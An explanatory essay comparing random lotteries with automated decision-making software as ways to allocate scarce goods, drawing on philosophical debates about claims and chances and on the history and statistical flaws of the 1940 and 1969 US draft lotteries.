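# What draft and admission lotteries show about the legitimacy of letting machines decide

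## What do lotteries and automated decisions have in common?

On 1 December 1969, officials in Washington drew 366 plastic capsules from a glass container to set the order in which the United States would call young men into military service. Each capsule held a day of the year, and September 14 came out first. The Selective Service System's *Vietnam Lotteries*, the draft agency's account, records that every man born on that date between 1944 and 1950 received number 1, and that the calls for 1970 went up to number 195.

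Like lotteries, software is now used to select people for jobs, loans, welfare payments and bail. If people will let a lottery decide who goes to war, why wouldn't they let a computer make these decisions?

A lottery picks people by chance from a defined group, called the eligibility pool. The act of picking is the draw. A decision-making model is software that scores, ranks or selects people using data about them, such as a program that ranks job applicants or estimates for a judge how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Both replace the judgment of an official, who might favor a friend's son. But the draft capsules held no information about the men except their birthdays, while a model uses facts about the person.

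### Sharing out what cannot be divided

People use lotteries when a good is scarce and dividing it would spoil it. A lottery gives everyone an equal chance at the good instead of an equal share. *Taming Chance* (Elster, 1987) starts from equal division, the obvious answer when smaller pieces are still worth having. Solomon's proposal to cut the disputed child in two treats both women equally but leaves neither with anything. The soldiers at the crucifixion split Jesus's clothes four ways but cast lots for the coat, because it had no seam. An army could take everybody for one year, but Elster points out that it often does better with half the age group for two years. Exemption from a burden also counts as a good, so a draft and an oversubscribed school pose the same problem.

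Markets allocate many scarce things, but not all of them. Roth's (1993) review of Elster's *Local Justice* lists army service, organs for transplant, immigration and places at particular kindergartens and colleges as examples of what other institutions allocate. Five methods are common, and institutions often mix them.

Discretion is the freedom of an official or committee to decide a case by their own judgement. Before the 1969 draft lottery, thousands of local volunteer boards picked the draftees. The Vietnam War Commemoration's *First Military Draft Lottery* mentions allegations that some boards discriminated and showed favouritism. Doctors once had similar freedom in choosing transplant patients. In its description of a volume of case studies edited by Elster, the Russell Sage Foundation notes that the public came to see this discretion as more unfair than compassionate.

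In a queue, goods go to whoever came first, which works better for goods that everybody will eventually get than for goods that will run out. With a price, they go to whoever will pay. In the 1850s, France let men avoid military service by paying a tax, and used the proceeds to attract volunteers. Between the world wars, Norway combined price and chance by drawing lots for an extra three weeks of service and letting the men who lost buy a substitute.

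Direct allocation gives a good to the people with the highest scores or the strongest claims, without using chance. A claim is a reason, owed to a person, for giving them the good. At the end of the Second World War the American army released soldiers by points, earned mainly for the length and danger of their service and for dependants at home. Somebody has to choose what earns points, even though such scores look objective. In the same war, scarce penicillin went to soldiers with venereal disease, who could soon fight again, ahead of men with battle wounds. Even need is ambiguous in Elster's account, since the person who is worst off may not be the one who would benefit most.

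The remaining method is the lottery. Usually everyone in the pool has the same chance, but a weighted lottery gives some people a higher chance for a stated reason. Georgia's land lottery of 1832 gave orphans, Revolutionary War veterans and heads of families two chances instead of one. When Elster wrote, West German medical schools made an applicant's chance of admission proportional to a points score. Israel used points to decide whether an applicant for public housing could enter the draw for the best homes or the one for less attractive homes.

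None of these methods suits every case. The American Marketing Association's *How to Distribute Scarce Goods and Services* (2021) reports that people's idea of the right rule depends on what is being distributed and on whether the people competing for it have similar preferences. This is a reason to be cautious about general claims that the public likes or dislikes lotteries.

Most decision-making models fall under direct allocation, since they produce a score or a yes or no that settles or steers who gets what. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's (2023) textbook on fairness and machine learning, describes three ways to build these models. Programmers may turn a rule that officials wrote by hand, such as the conditions for a benefit, into code. They may train software to copy earlier human judgements, as when a program marks essays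 the way teachers have marked them. Or they may have software search past records for patterns that predict something of interest, such as which borrowers repay, and make a rule out of those patterns.

Elster, following the seventeenth-century writer Thomas Gataker, describes a lottery as an intentional choice to decide by an unintentional mechanism. The description fits a model nearly as well, since people chose to use it and chose its goal. A lottery's designers decide who is in the pool and at what odds, but a model's designers also decide which facts about a person count and for what purpose. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, adds that officials rarely state their goals in advance and instead work them out policy by policy, whereas a model's goal must be written down before it can run. Narayanan argues that in organ transplantation, the move to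 models prioritized the greatest total benefit over other moral considerations, and the public hardly noticed.

A model may also use facts that are irrelevant to the decision. When outsiders tested Retorio, a program that assessed job applicants on video, the same recording scored much higher after they digitally added a bookshelf to the background or glasses to the face. Narayanan describes hiring tools that do not work as elaborate random number generators. By that description they are a kind of lottery, but a bad one, because something as irrelevant as a bookshelf improves an applicant's odds and those who lose believe they were assessed.

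Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan take from Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman a distinction between two kinds of arbitrary decision. In one, the decision-maker follows no consistent rule. In the other, the rule has no good reason behind it, like choosing a track team by the colour of the runners' shoes. A well-run lottery applies its rule consistently, but it offers no reason why this person won and that one lost. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan think it unlikely that people would tolerate employers, lenders or admission officers who decided by coin toss, because a toss shows too little respect for what is at stake. They give no survey evidence for this, and the claim is too sweeping, since Elster lists school and university admissions in several countries among the uses of random drawing, within a pool of applicants who had first met other criteria.

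### Legitimacy and perceived legitimacy

Legitimacy is the quality of a decision-maker or procedure that gives people good reason to accept its decisions, even unwelcome ones. It can differ from perceived legitimacy, which is whether people in fact regard the decision-maker or procedure as rightful. Researchers study perceived legitimacy through surveys, experiments and people's behavior. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) traces the study of perceptions to the sociologist Max Weber, who held that a regime is legitimate when the people under it believe in it. Most philosophers ask instead whether the regime's power is justified. The political theorist David Beetham takes a position between these, asking whether people's own beliefs could justify an institution and not just whether they approve of it.

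People can trust institutions that do not deserve it. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (Stone and Mittelstadt, 2024) gives the examples of Volkswagen, Wells Fargo and Enron, which all seemed upstanding until their misconduct came out. People can also wrongly believe that a lottery gives everyone an equal chance. Elster cites the American draft lottery of 1940, which used serial numbers from 1 to 9,000. None of the first 2,400 numbers drawn fell between 300 and 600, which with proper mixing would happen less than once in 10⁴¹ tries.

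Conversely, an honest draw can look crooked. Elster imagines ten prizes for a class of twenty pupils and a sound machine that happens to pick every second name in the register. Nobody has been wronged, but the pupils could be excused for being suspicious until they had satisfied themselves that the machine was sound. People are poor judges of what chance looks like. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked subjects about dealing twenty marbles at random to five children. The subjects thought a split of 4-4-4-4-4 less likely than one of 4-4-5-4-3, although it is 1.25 times as likely. Elster suggests that they were comparing the even split with all the splits in which one child gets five marbles, another gets three and the rest get four. Together, those splits are sixteen times as likely as the even one.

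Stone and Mittelstadt think people are especially likely to misplace their trust in automated decisions, because they stop questioning institutions they deal with every day, software seems objective, and its owners often keep its workings secret. They base this argument on other people's studies and don't test it themselves. The argument also covers only misplaced trust. People could be wrongly suspicious of a sound model too, just as they can be of a sound draw.

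Perceived legitimacy matters because authorities depend on people going along with them. Tyler (2006), in *Why people obey the law*, concludes that people obey mainly because they respect authorities they consider legitimate, not because they fear punishment. *Obeying the Law in America*, Tyler's short account of this work, cites a review in which people's estimates of the chance of getting caught and punished explained about 5 percent of the variation in drug use. This finding leaves room for legitimacy to influence behavior but does not prove that it does. Tyler and Mentovich (2023), in *Mechanisms of Legal Effect*, name two components of perceived legitimacy, a felt obligation to obey and trust in the authorities.

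### What makes a procedure seem fair

Procedural justice is fairness in how a decision is reached, as distinct from who wins. The psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker began studying it systematically in the early 1970s with simulated legal disputes. They separated control over the process, meaning the chance to present one's evidence, from control over the verdict. Bobocel and Gosse (2015) recount in *Procedural Justice* that disputants preferred procedures that let them present their case, even when a third party fully controlled the verdict, because they thought these procedures were fairer. Later researchers called this chance to be heard "voice" and have repeatedly found that it makes people more willing to accept results they dislike.

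Lotteries give nobody a voice at the draw, and how much that matters depends on why people want one. Thibaut and Walker thought that people want a say because it might sway the result. If that is the only reason, a lottery deprives them of little, since no argument could change the draw. MacCoun (2005), in *Voice, Control, and Belonging*, a review of the field, cites work by Tyler and Allan Lind which suggests that people also value a hearing as a mark of respect. In that case the lack of a hearing is a real loss, and an equal chance has to make up for it in some other way.

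The psychologist Gerald Leventhal proposed a longer list in 1980, with six rules he thought people use to judge an allocation procedure. The list was mostly speculative at the time, but Bobocel and Gosse report that evidence for the rules has since accumulated. A lottery meets some of them much better than others.

| Leventhal's rule | What it requires | Does a lottery meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The same treatment across people and over time | Yes for treatment; the results differ by design |
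| Bias suppression | No self-interest or fixed preconceptions | Yes at the draw, if the mixing is sound; the rules of the pool can still favour some people |
| Accuracy | As much good information as possible | No; the draw uses no information about anybody's claim |
| Correctability | A way to reverse wrong decisions | Only for faults in the pool or the draw |
| Representativeness | Attention to the concerns of everyone affected | Not at the draw; possible when people settle the rules |
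| Ethicality | A fit with prevailing moral values | Depends on the good and on the society |

A lottery passes only if people run it well. In a New Jersey case, *State v. Long*, the defence showed that the list for drawing jurors in Atlantic City held about 180,000 names for 130,000 people, which gave almost 40 percent of them a double chance of selection.

*What Is Procedural Justice?* (Tyler, 1988) offers evidence from Chicago on how much each rule matters to people. Interviewers telephoned 1,575 residents in the spring of 1984, and the paper analyses the 652 who reported substantial dealings with the police or courts in the past year. On average, judgements of fairness explained 24 percent of the variation in people's satisfaction and views of the authorities that other factors left unexplained. Once fairness was accounted for, how favourable the result and treatment had been explained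 only about 1 percent more. These figures combine the fairness of the result with the fairness of the procedure, and people's ratings of the two were closely related. Respondents also answered every question in a single interview, so some may have called a procedure fair because they had come away satisfied.

Tyler found that seven things shaped people's judgments of whether a procedure was fair: how hard the authorities tried to be fair, their honesty, their ethical conduct, the chance to state one's case, the quality of the decision, the chance to correct errors, and the absence of bias. Consistency was not among them, although four earlier studies had ranked it first. This complicates the case for lotteries, whose main strength is equal treatment. Consistency may have been missing because respondents had few comparisons to draw on, since only a third knew of a recent similar experience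 among family, friends or neighbours. Applicants to the same school can compare more easily. Tyler also found that the criteria varied with the type of encounter, so a ranking based on traffic stops and calls for help may not apply to allocating places.

*High procedural fairness* reports that when employees think an organisation's procedure is fair, an unfavourable result reduces their support for the organisation less but lowers their opinion of themselves more. This is probably because losing a fair contest seems to reveal something about the loser. A lottery may have an advantage here over any method that scores people, by hand or by machine, because losing a draw reveals nothing about the loser.

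A lottery fails the accuracy rule outright, but it also cannot be wrong about a person, because it makes no claim about him. A man with a low draft number could ask whether the officials had mixed the capsules properly, but he could not argue that the number misdescribed him. A model's output can misdescribe a person. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan retell a case from a system that assessed sick people's eligibility for a caregiver at public expense. One field asked about foot problems, and the assessor entered that the patient had none because the patient was an amputee.

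## Why would anyone call a random draw fair?

A draw ignores every fact about the candidates, including facts that ought to count. Three writers make much of the modern case for calling it fair anyway. The philosopher John Broome argues that when a good cannot go to everyone with a claim to it, each should at least get a chance at it. The political theorist Peter Stone argues that a lottery keeps bad reasons out of the decision. Elster argues that drawing lots is an honest way to choose when no good reasons are left for deciding.

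### Claims and chances

Broome's theory, set out in his 1990 paper "Fairness", rests on the idea of a claim. Many reasons for giving somebody a good do not amount to claims. Fumagalli (2021) points out in *We Should Not Use Randomization Procedures to Allocate Scarce Life-Saving Resources* that a patient has no claim to a drug merely because they think it would help. Claims can come from need, desert or merit, and some arise only when there is something to hand out. The best applicant for a job has no claim on a firm without a vacancy, but may have one once a post opens.

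*Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (Jain, Creel and Wilson, 2024) applies the theory to automated decisions and distinguishes claims from rights and benefits. A right settles what has to happen. Officials who care only about benefits add them up and have nothing more to say to the person who missed out. A claim can be outweighed by a stronger one without disappearing, so the person who loses still hasn't received what she was owed.

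For Broome, fairness means satisfying claims in proportion to their strength. If two people have equal claims to £100, each should get £50. Fairness depends only on how people fare compared with each other. Piller (2017), in *Treating Broome Fairly*, quotes Broome accepting that an allocation is perfectly fair if all the candidates get the same amount, even if they get nothing. So a hospital that threw away a kidney two patients needed equally would be treating them fairly, and the reason not to do it must be something other than fairness. Saunders (2010), in *Fairness between competing claims*, counts this against the theory. Broome accepts that fairness is one consideration among several. In *Kamm on fairness* (1998), he holds that tossing a coin is the only fair way to choose between saving five people and saving one, but that you should save the five without tossing because the greater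 good overrides fairness.

If two patients have equal claims to one kidney, one will get everything and the other nothing, so some unfairness is unavoidable. Broome proposes a lottery because an equal chance gives each patient what he calls a "surrogate satisfaction" of the claim, a partial substitute for the kidney itself. He argues that if patients with equal claims each deserve an even chance, it would be odd for a patient with a slightly weaker claim to deserve no chance at all. The lottery should therefore be weighted by the strength of each patient's claim.

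### What the chance costs

Suppose Ada and Ben both have a claim to a single good, and Ada's claim is three times as strong as Ben's. Direct allocation gives the good to Ada. An equal lottery gives each of them a 1/2 chance, ignoring the difference in their claims. A weighted lottery gives each a chance in proportion to the strength of their claim, so Ada gets 3/4 and Ben 1/4.

| Procedure | Ada's chance (claim of 3) | Ben's chance (claim of 1) | Expected strength of the claim satisfied |
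|---|---|---|---|
| Direct allocation | 100% | 0% | 3 |
| Equal lottery | 50% | 50% | 2 |
| Lottery weighted by claims | 75% | 25% | 2.5 |

The last column is the sum of each claim's strength times its chance. For the weighted lottery that is 0.75 × 3 + 0.25 × 1 = 2.5. This is an average over many such cases, since in any one case the good goes to a claim of either 3 or 1. Expected strength is a third lower under the equal lottery than under direct allocation, and a sixth lower under the weighted lottery.

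How much a lottery gives up depends on the gap between the claims. If the claims are 51 and 49, direct allocation scores 51 and either lottery scores about 50, so giving both people a chance loses very little. If they are 99 and 1, an equal lottery still scores 50 but a weighted one scores 98. With two people, a weighted lottery never loses more than about 17 percent of direct allocation's score, and claims of 3 and 1 are close to the worst case. The loss can be larger with more people. If Ada has a claim of 3 and competes with nine others whose claims are 1 each, her chance falls to 3 in 12 and the expected strength falls to 1.5, half of what direct allocation achieves.

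Elster tests Broome's proposal on ten kidneys and twenty patients. With a kidney, the ten old patients would each live five more years and the ten young patients twenty. If those years measure need, each old patient should have one chance in five and each young patient four in five. On average, two old and eight young patients would get kidneys, gaining 170 years of life in total. Giving all ten kidneys to the young would yield 200 years, and an equal lottery about 125. Most of the kidneys could still go to the old by chance, but officials could prevent this by reserving two for the old and eight for the young and drawing within each group. Even then, Elster leans against the proposal because two young patients would lose out to people who needed a kidney much less, and would see this as a gross injustice.

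All these sums assume that the strength of a claim can be measured. Officials who allocate directly only need to know that Ada's claim is stronger than Ben's, but to run a weighted lottery they also need to know how much stronger it is, such as three times rather than twice. Fumagalli cites James Kirkpatrick and Nick Eastwood, who think that working out the right weights is almost impossible. Jain and colleagues reply that every method of allocation, including one that maximizes benefit, has to put numbers on uncertain things. This is true of methods that add up benefits, but a doctor can rank two patients by need without saying how much greater one patient's need is.

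### Lotteries between groups

Weighted lotteries produce stranger results when a rescuer has to choose between groups of people. The philosopher John Taurek started the debate over such choices in 1977 by denying that we must always save the larger group. Some of his readers would give each group an equal chance, and others would save the larger one outright. A weighted lottery is a compromise that gives each group a chance in proportion to its size. If one person is stranded on one rock and two on another, the person alone gets a 1/3 chance and the pair get 2/3. *A defence of weighted lotteries in life saving cases* (Saunders 2009) defends this compromise as both fair and sensitive to numbers.

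But a larger group can still be likely to lose when there are many small ones. Tank, Wendler and Carstensen-Mainka (2024), in *Absolute Fairness and Weighted Lotteries*, imagine 1,500 people in danger, of whom a rescuer can save either one group of 500 or any one of 500 separate pairs. If every person adds equally to their group's chance in the lottery, the group of 500 has a 1/3 chance, so two times out of three the rescuer will save two people and leave the 500 to die.

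The trouble gets worse when one person belongs to several groups. Vong's *Weighing Up Weighted Lotteries* (2020) argues that existing weighted lotteries fail in such cases and proposes a new one. In Vong's test case, a rescuer can save the first 500 of 1,000 people, the last 500, or any two people. Under a lottery that the philosopher Jens Timmermann proposed, the rescuer draws one person, then draws again among those who could be saved along with that person, and so on. If the first two people drawn come from the same half, the rescuer saves all 500 people in it. If they come from different halves, the rescuer can save only those two. The chance of that is 50.05 percent, a result Vong considers deeply implausible.

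Vong's lottery cuts the chance of saving the 500 to about 33 percent. Tank and colleagues then changed the case so that the rescuer could save any three people instead of any two, and that chance fell to about 25 percent, so Vong's lottery also fails by his own standard. They conclude that there is no useful pass mark here, and that it is better to compare lotteries by the share of people each can be expected to save. Vong's lottery does well on that measure.

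Adams (2020), in *The Disrespectfulness of Weighted Survival Lotteries*, finds a different problem, which arises when a rescuer learns something new after drawing. A swimmer sees one person on the first rock and two on the second, draws with odds of 1/3 and 2/3, and the first rock wins. On the way there he notices a third person on the second rock. He draws again with odds of 1/4 and 3/4, and the second rock wins. Then he notices one more person on each rock. There are now two people on the first and four on the second, so the odds in his original draw were right after all. If a correctly weighted draw is binding, he has to turn back toward the first rock. Noticing one more person on each rock has reversed his duty, though those two people matter equally.

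The swimmer can avoid this by drawing again whenever the list changes, and Adams accepts that this solves the problem. An official running a school lottery can more simply close the list before the draw. The puzzles about groups also matter less for schools and armies, because each place or exemption usually goes to one person. Ada's problem still applies, since many weak claims can swamp a strong one.

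### Is a chance worth anything?

David Wasserman's 1996 paper "Let Them Eat Chances" belongs to a line of criticism that a chance of a benefit is not itself a benefit, so handing out chances does not share out the good. A patient who loses a draw for a kidney still has no kidney. Henning, in *From Choice to Chance?*, supports this criticism with an example in which hungry people each receive a can opener before somebody allocates a single can of food. Each person has reason to take an opener, because it will be useful to whoever gets the can. But it would be a cruel joke to tell the others that they at least have an opener.

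In another of Henning's examples, a rescuer can reach only one of two people, and you are one of them. The rescuer will either toss a coin to choose or save the person whose name they have already written down. As far as you know, either name is equally likely to be the one written. You have no reason to pay for the coin toss, because your prospects of survival are the same either way. If a chance were a good in its own right, the coin toss would give you that good in addition to a 50 percent prospect of living, which counts the same thing twice.

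In an earlier paper, Saunders defended lotteries by replying that a chance must be a benefit because almost everyone would rather have one than not. Henning agrees that people have this preference, but thinks it shows only that a chance is better than no chance, not that a lottery is better than every other way of choosing. The philosopher Derek Parfit accepted that the chance of a benefit is not a benefit, but thought we should still not ignore the chance. Fumagalli, who quotes Parfit, answers that a large difference in need should matter more.

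Henning's examples make it hard to believe that a chance at a kidney is itself a small share of the kidney. They are less effective against the idea that it matters how the loser was treated in the procedure. An official who tosses a coin can tell the loser that she had the same chance as the winner, while one who chose on a whim can only tell her that he picked the other person for no particular reason. Henning admits that the second explanation is less consoling and that he shares the intuition behind lotteries to some extent, but he thinks the intuition comes from confusing equal chances with equal opportunity and from wanting tragic choices to feel less tragic.

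### Keeping bad reasons out

Equality by Lot's *The Luck of the Draw* (2011), a blog review of Stone's book of the same name, explains that Stone distinguishes lotteries by their "sanitizing effect", which keeps reasons of every kind out of the decision. An official who draws names cannot act on a bribe, a grudge or a prejudice, because the official's opinion of the candidates has no influence on which name comes out. This argument holds even if a chance of winning is worth nothing. In *Three Arguments for Lotteries*, Stone maintains that Elster's arguments from indeterminacy, fairness and incentives all rely on this effect.

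A lottery excludes good reasons along with bad ones. Stone therefore recommends one only when the danger from bad reasons outweighs the help that good ones would give, and thinks it would be unfair to toss a coin between a moderately sick patient and a critically ill one. Fumagalli objects that this test does not explain how to tell good reasons from bad ones or what to do when people disagree about them. That objection is fair for good reasons, but people agree much more readily about bad ones, such as a bribe or an official's wish to favor a cousin.

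Henning makes the more serious objection that other procedures also keep out bad reasons. Suppose a rescuer can save only one of two people and does not know their birthdays. He rolls a 365-sided die to choose a day of the year and saves the person whose birthday comes next. If Ada's birthday falls a week before Ben's, she will win about 98 percent of the time. The chances are unequal, yet no prejudice against Ben could have affected the result. Henning thinks the rescuer could even just pick someone, provided nothing objectionable influenced the choice.

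A lottery also does nothing about bias at the earlier stage, when somebody judges whether the candidates' claims are equal. Henning points out that a sexist choosing between an equally deserving man and woman will probably judge the woman less deserving, rather than see the two as equal and favor the man only at the last step.

Another advantage of a lottery, Wasserman suggests, is that everyone can see that no bad reason influenced the choice. A private rescuer may not owe anyone such proof, but a government probably does. Henning accepts that public institutions may have this duty but thinks a quota would meet it better. If a hospital has to save one woman for every man, its doctors can choose freely within that rule and nobody can accuse the hospital of favoring men, whereas a hospital that tossed coins might save mostly men by luck.

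Henning's example assumes a society in which people differ in no important way except sex. In a real town, a head teacher with a quota of ten girls and ten boys could still fill it with friends' children, and the other parents would have no way to find out. A public draw rules out every kind of favoritism, including kinds nobody thought to guard against with a quota. This seems to be the best reason for institutions, as opposed to lone rescuers, to use a lottery.

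### When the good reasons run out

Elster describes three situations in which reasons cannot settle a choice. Candidates may be exactly tied, for example in votes or points. They may differ so little that finding out who is better would not be worth the effort. Or their merits may be impossible to compare. A hospital that wanted to treat the more useful patient first, for instance, would have to decide whether a tax lawyer or a public defender does more for society.

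Elster uses child custody disputes to show how trying to find the best answer can do harm. A court can try to discover which parent would raise the child better, but in most cases neither is clearly unfit and the evidence is thin. As the case drags on, the parents grow more hostile and the child suffers. This may harm the child more than a wrong decision would, so Elster thinks tossing a coin could be kinder, though some people find this callous. Elster also argues that job and college applicants have a right to equal concern and respect, which a lottery does not violate, but no right to a finely tuned assessment.

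When officials have no reason left to prefer one candidate over another, a lottery is allowed, but so is choosing the tallest. Elster gives several reasons to prefer the lottery. It is simple and works for any group of people. Height and good looks already bring advantages such as higher pay, so selecting on them would add to existing inequalities. And when people can change the trait that officials select on, they will go to wasteful lengths to change it. Elster thinks this waste can justify a lottery even where a good criterion exists. Physical fitness might be the only relevant qualification for a soldier, but men have injured themselves to avoid service. Work experience might be a good qualification for medical school, but applicants could waste years earning points for it.

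Lotteries can discourage useful effort. A family could choose one child by lot to inherit the whole farm, which would be fair and would keep the land in one piece. Elster has never found a family that did this, and suspects the reason is that no child would have time to prepare for running the farm.

Elster considers honesty the basic reason for using lotteries. Some decisions will be arbitrary whatever we do, and by drawing lots we admit it. People resist this because they want reasons for what they do, and they invent them if necessary. In an experiment by Amos Tversky, subjects could take one of two apartments or keep looking and risk losing both. Some subjects saw two good apartments, one cheaper and the other closer to campus. Others saw two poor apartments, one of which was both cheaper and closer. More people kept looking when both apartments were good, apparently because the choice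 between them was hard. Admissions officers who keep adding essays and interviews to separate nearly identical applicants may be doing something similar.

### Letting the stronger claim win

Fumagalli makes the fullest case for direct allocation, writing about intensive care beds, organs and vaccines. Doctors can usually rank patients by need and by how much treatment would help, and when they can, they should treat the patient with the strongest claim. Exact ties are rare, and the slightest change in either patient's condition would break one. Respecting people's lives equally does not imply that they have equal claims to a particular bed. Nor does it seem unfair to favor a stronger claim over a weaker one. The philosopher Brad Hooker sees nothing wrong with one person getting a good if their claim to it is far stronger than another's.

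Broome's defenders answer that his argument extends from exactly equal claims to roughly equal ones. If two people have claims of 51 and 49, they argue, giving the good directly to the first treats the second as if she were owed nothing, when she is owed almost as much. Fumagalli replies that this assumes what it needs to prove, which is that fairness requires a 49 percent chance for a claim of 49. He adds that nobody has explained how small a difference must be before a lottery becomes fairer than helping the person with the stronger claim.

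Fumagalli is persuasive about large, obvious differences, and Elster agrees that a patient certain to die within weeks should not be a candidate for a transplant. Fumagalli's argument is weaker for small differences, because officials measure claims with error. If an assessment can easily be off by five points, a score of 51 is poor evidence of a stronger claim than a score of 49, and direct allocation rewards luck in the measurement. Fumagalli replies that decision-makers need to identify only the main reasons and can often collect more information. Collecting it is worth a great deal of effort when lives depend on the result, but less when a child will go to one decent school or another. Elster's argument about the burden of finding out is also most convincing in cases like the school choice.

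Direct allocation can be biased too. Fumagalli would hide facts such as race and wealth from the people who decide, and notes that prejudice can also influence the weights in a weighted lottery. An equal lottery has no weights for prejudice to influence, but it cannot make up for existing disadvantages.

### Where the defenders agree

Broome, Stone and Elster would disagree about Ada and Ben. Broome would say that fairness gives Ben his 25 percent, though other considerations might override it, whereas Elster would probably give the good to Ada. They largely agree that the case for a lottery is strongest when the good cannot be divided or would be ruined by division, the claims to it are roughly equal, and officials could not discover, at an acceptable cost, a better reason for choosing one person over another.

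Whether a particular lottery meets these conditions is a matter of judgment. A draft comes close to meeting them if it chooses among healthy nineteen-year-olds with no dependants and the army needs only some of them. If the same draft exempts college students, somebody has decided that a student has a stronger claim to stay at home than a factory worker of the same age, and the draw cannot correct that decision.

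## Did lotteries make the American draft acceptable?

Until the end of 1969, the United States chose draftees without a lottery and let many students defer, or postpone, their service. Young men reported to a local draft board when they turned eighteen, and the board had wide freedom to call them up or defer them. *How Does a Statistician Raise an Army?* (Johnson, Dawes and Conley, 2019) cites research showing that the boards conscripted high school graduates, poor men and black men at higher rates. Men in big cities, the Northeast, the mid-Atlantic states, the Rockies and the Pacific coast were also more likely to be drafted.

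Two rules made this worse. Boards called the oldest men first, so a man could live under threat of the draft for years. Each locality also had a quota, which the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* bases on the number of men there who are liable to serve and not deferred. A board could therefore reduce its quota by granting more deferments.

In 1967 a presidential commission recommended a lottery, and President Lyndon Johnson asked Congress for a "Fair And Impartial Random" system, or FAIR. Congress instead forbade any lottery without its specific approval. According to Fienberg (1971), in *Randomization and Social Affairs*, the opponents worried that fewer men would enlist or train as officers, and did not object to choosing men at random. Enlistment would fall presumably because many men volunteered only to get ahead of the draft and would not need to if they drew a safe number.

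Richard Nixon campaigned in 1968 on a fairer draft and persuaded Congress to lift the ban on a draft lottery. On 26 November 1969, the day the repeal became law, he ordered a drawing for 1 December.

The lottery decided only the order in which men were called. Local boards still decided who was eligible, and college students could still get deferments, which favored wealthier men, as The Saturday Evening Post's *The 1969 Draft Lottery Didn't Solve Nixon's Problems* (2019) points out. Local quotas also remained in the law until 1971, when Congress let the president set them aside. Until then, two men with the same lottery number could fare differently because their boards had different quotas.

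### The lotteries of 1917 and 1940

Nixon's staff took the idea of a draft lottery from the two world wars. In July 1917 officials drew 10,500 black capsules from a glass bowl to set the order of call. Several days earlier they had published the serial number of every registered man, so that nobody could suspect them of matching numbers to men after the draw. Before the first capsule came out, Secretary of War Newton Baker promised both fairness and "all those appearances of fairness which are necessary to satisfy the country." Fienberg found no sign that anyone ever tested the 1917 results statistically.

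The army reused the same bowl in 1940. It was too small for the 9,000 capsules, which were larger than the old ones, so officials raised the rim with a plastic collar. Workers had packed the capsules into boxes of about a hundred, roughly in numerical order, and officials emptied the boxes into the bowl one at a time. They stirred the capsules with a small paddle made from a rafter of Independence Hall. Witnesses complained that the paddle could not reach deep enough, and some capsules broke open. Six numbers were missing at the end, so officials had to hold a "little lottery" for them.

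The result was the gap in the numbers described earlier. Two University of Chicago academics, Walter Bartky and Samuel Stouffer, pointed it out in the *Chicago Tribune*. The director of Selective Service, the agency that runs the draft, conceded in his report to the president that the stirring had not properly mixed the lots of a hundred.

Yet the 1940 draw probably did little injustice. Each local board had shuffled its registration cards before numbering them. If the boards shuffled well, serial numbers were already random, and the clusters in the bowl harmed no particular kind of man. Fienberg calls the shuffle and the draw together a double attempt at randomization. The 1969 lottery used birthdays, which could not be randomly assigned, so all the randomness had to come from the bowl.

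### How officials prepared the 1969 draw

Captain William Pascoe, the agency's chief of public information, and Colonel Charles Fox packed the capsules over the weekend before the draw, while a magazine editor watched. Fienberg reprints the account in *The New York Times*, which Pascoe told him was basically correct:

1. The two men put the 31 January dates into capsules, placed them in a large wooden box and pushed them to one side with a cardboard divider.
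2. They poured the 29 February capsules into the empty side, counted them again and scraped them into the January ones with the divider.
3. They repeated this for every month. By the newspaper's count, the January capsules went through eleven rounds of mixing, the February ones ten and the December ones only one.
4. Fox shut the box, shook it several times and carried it up three flights of stairs. Before the draw it came down again.
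5. Pascoe poured the capsules into a bowl two feet deep, in public view. Nobody stirred them.
6. The people drawing mostly took capsules from the top, though now and then they reached deeper.

Pascoe did not know which end of the box he had poured from. If the early months came out first, the late months ended up on top in the bowl, where they were likely to be drawn first. If he poured from the other end, the late months were at the bottom, which favored men born in those months. Johnson and colleagues think the late dates were probably near the top. Members of a youth advisory committee did most of the drawing, and each quickly took seven or eight capsules, which left little time for digging. Johnson and colleagues add that definitive evidence is lacking.

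### How uneven the numbers were

In a properly random draw, the draft numbers assigned to each month's dates should average about 183.5, the midpoint of 1 to 366. A low number meant an early call. The table's third column gives each month's gap from 183.5 in standard errors, a measure of how far chance alone typically moves an average.

| Month | Average draft number | Standard errors from 183.5 |
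|---|---|---|
| January | 201.2 | +1.0 |
| February | 203.0 | +1.0 |
| March | 225.8 | +2.3 |
| April | 203.7 | +1.1 |
| May | 208.0 | +1.3 |
| June | 195.7 | +0.7 |
| July | 181.5 | −0.1 |
| August | 173.5 | −0.6 |
| September | 157.3 | −1.4 |
| October | 182.5 | −0.1 |
| November | 148.7 | −1.9 |
| December | 121.5 | −3.4 |

December's average was 62 below the midpoint, or about 3.4 standard errors. The numbers from 1 to 366 have a standard deviation of √((366² − 1)/12), or about 105.7. The average of 31 of them picked at random without repeats therefore has a standard error of 105.7/√31 × √(335/365), or about 18.2, and 62/18.2 is about 3.4.

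For a month named in advance, a gap that large in either direction would turn up about once in 1,500 fair draws. But December attracts attention because it is the most extreme of twelve months, and the most extreme month will look unusual even in a fair draw. Accounting for this raises the probability to about 1 in 130, which is still hard to attribute to chance. There was also a reason to suspect December before looking at any averages, since its capsules had gone into the box last.

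Other tests avoid the problem by using the whole year. Starr (1997), in *Nonrandom Risk*, split both the calendar and the draft numbers in half, with 183 in each half. In the second half of the year, 109 dates received a number in the lower half, compared with 74 in the first half of the year. A fair draw would produce a difference this large less than once in 2,000 tries. Starr also found a correlation of −0.226 between a date's place in the calendar and its draft number, when it should have been close to zero.

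The bias made a real difference to who was called up. The highest number called for 1970 was 195. In the list Starr published, 26 of the 31 December dates have numbers of 195 or lower, but only 14 of the 31 January dates do. A fair draw would have put about 16 or 17 dates from each month in that range.

### The reaction in Washington

On 13 December, twelve days after the draw, Laurence Lynn told Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, in a memo that the lottery had favored the months that went into the jar first. Kissinger passed this on to Nixon on 26 December. Three days later a White House aide wrote that Nixon "was disturbed" and that it was very important to clear up the deficiencies. The public learned of the problem on 4 January, when *The New York Times* reported that statisticians and politicians were challenging the result.

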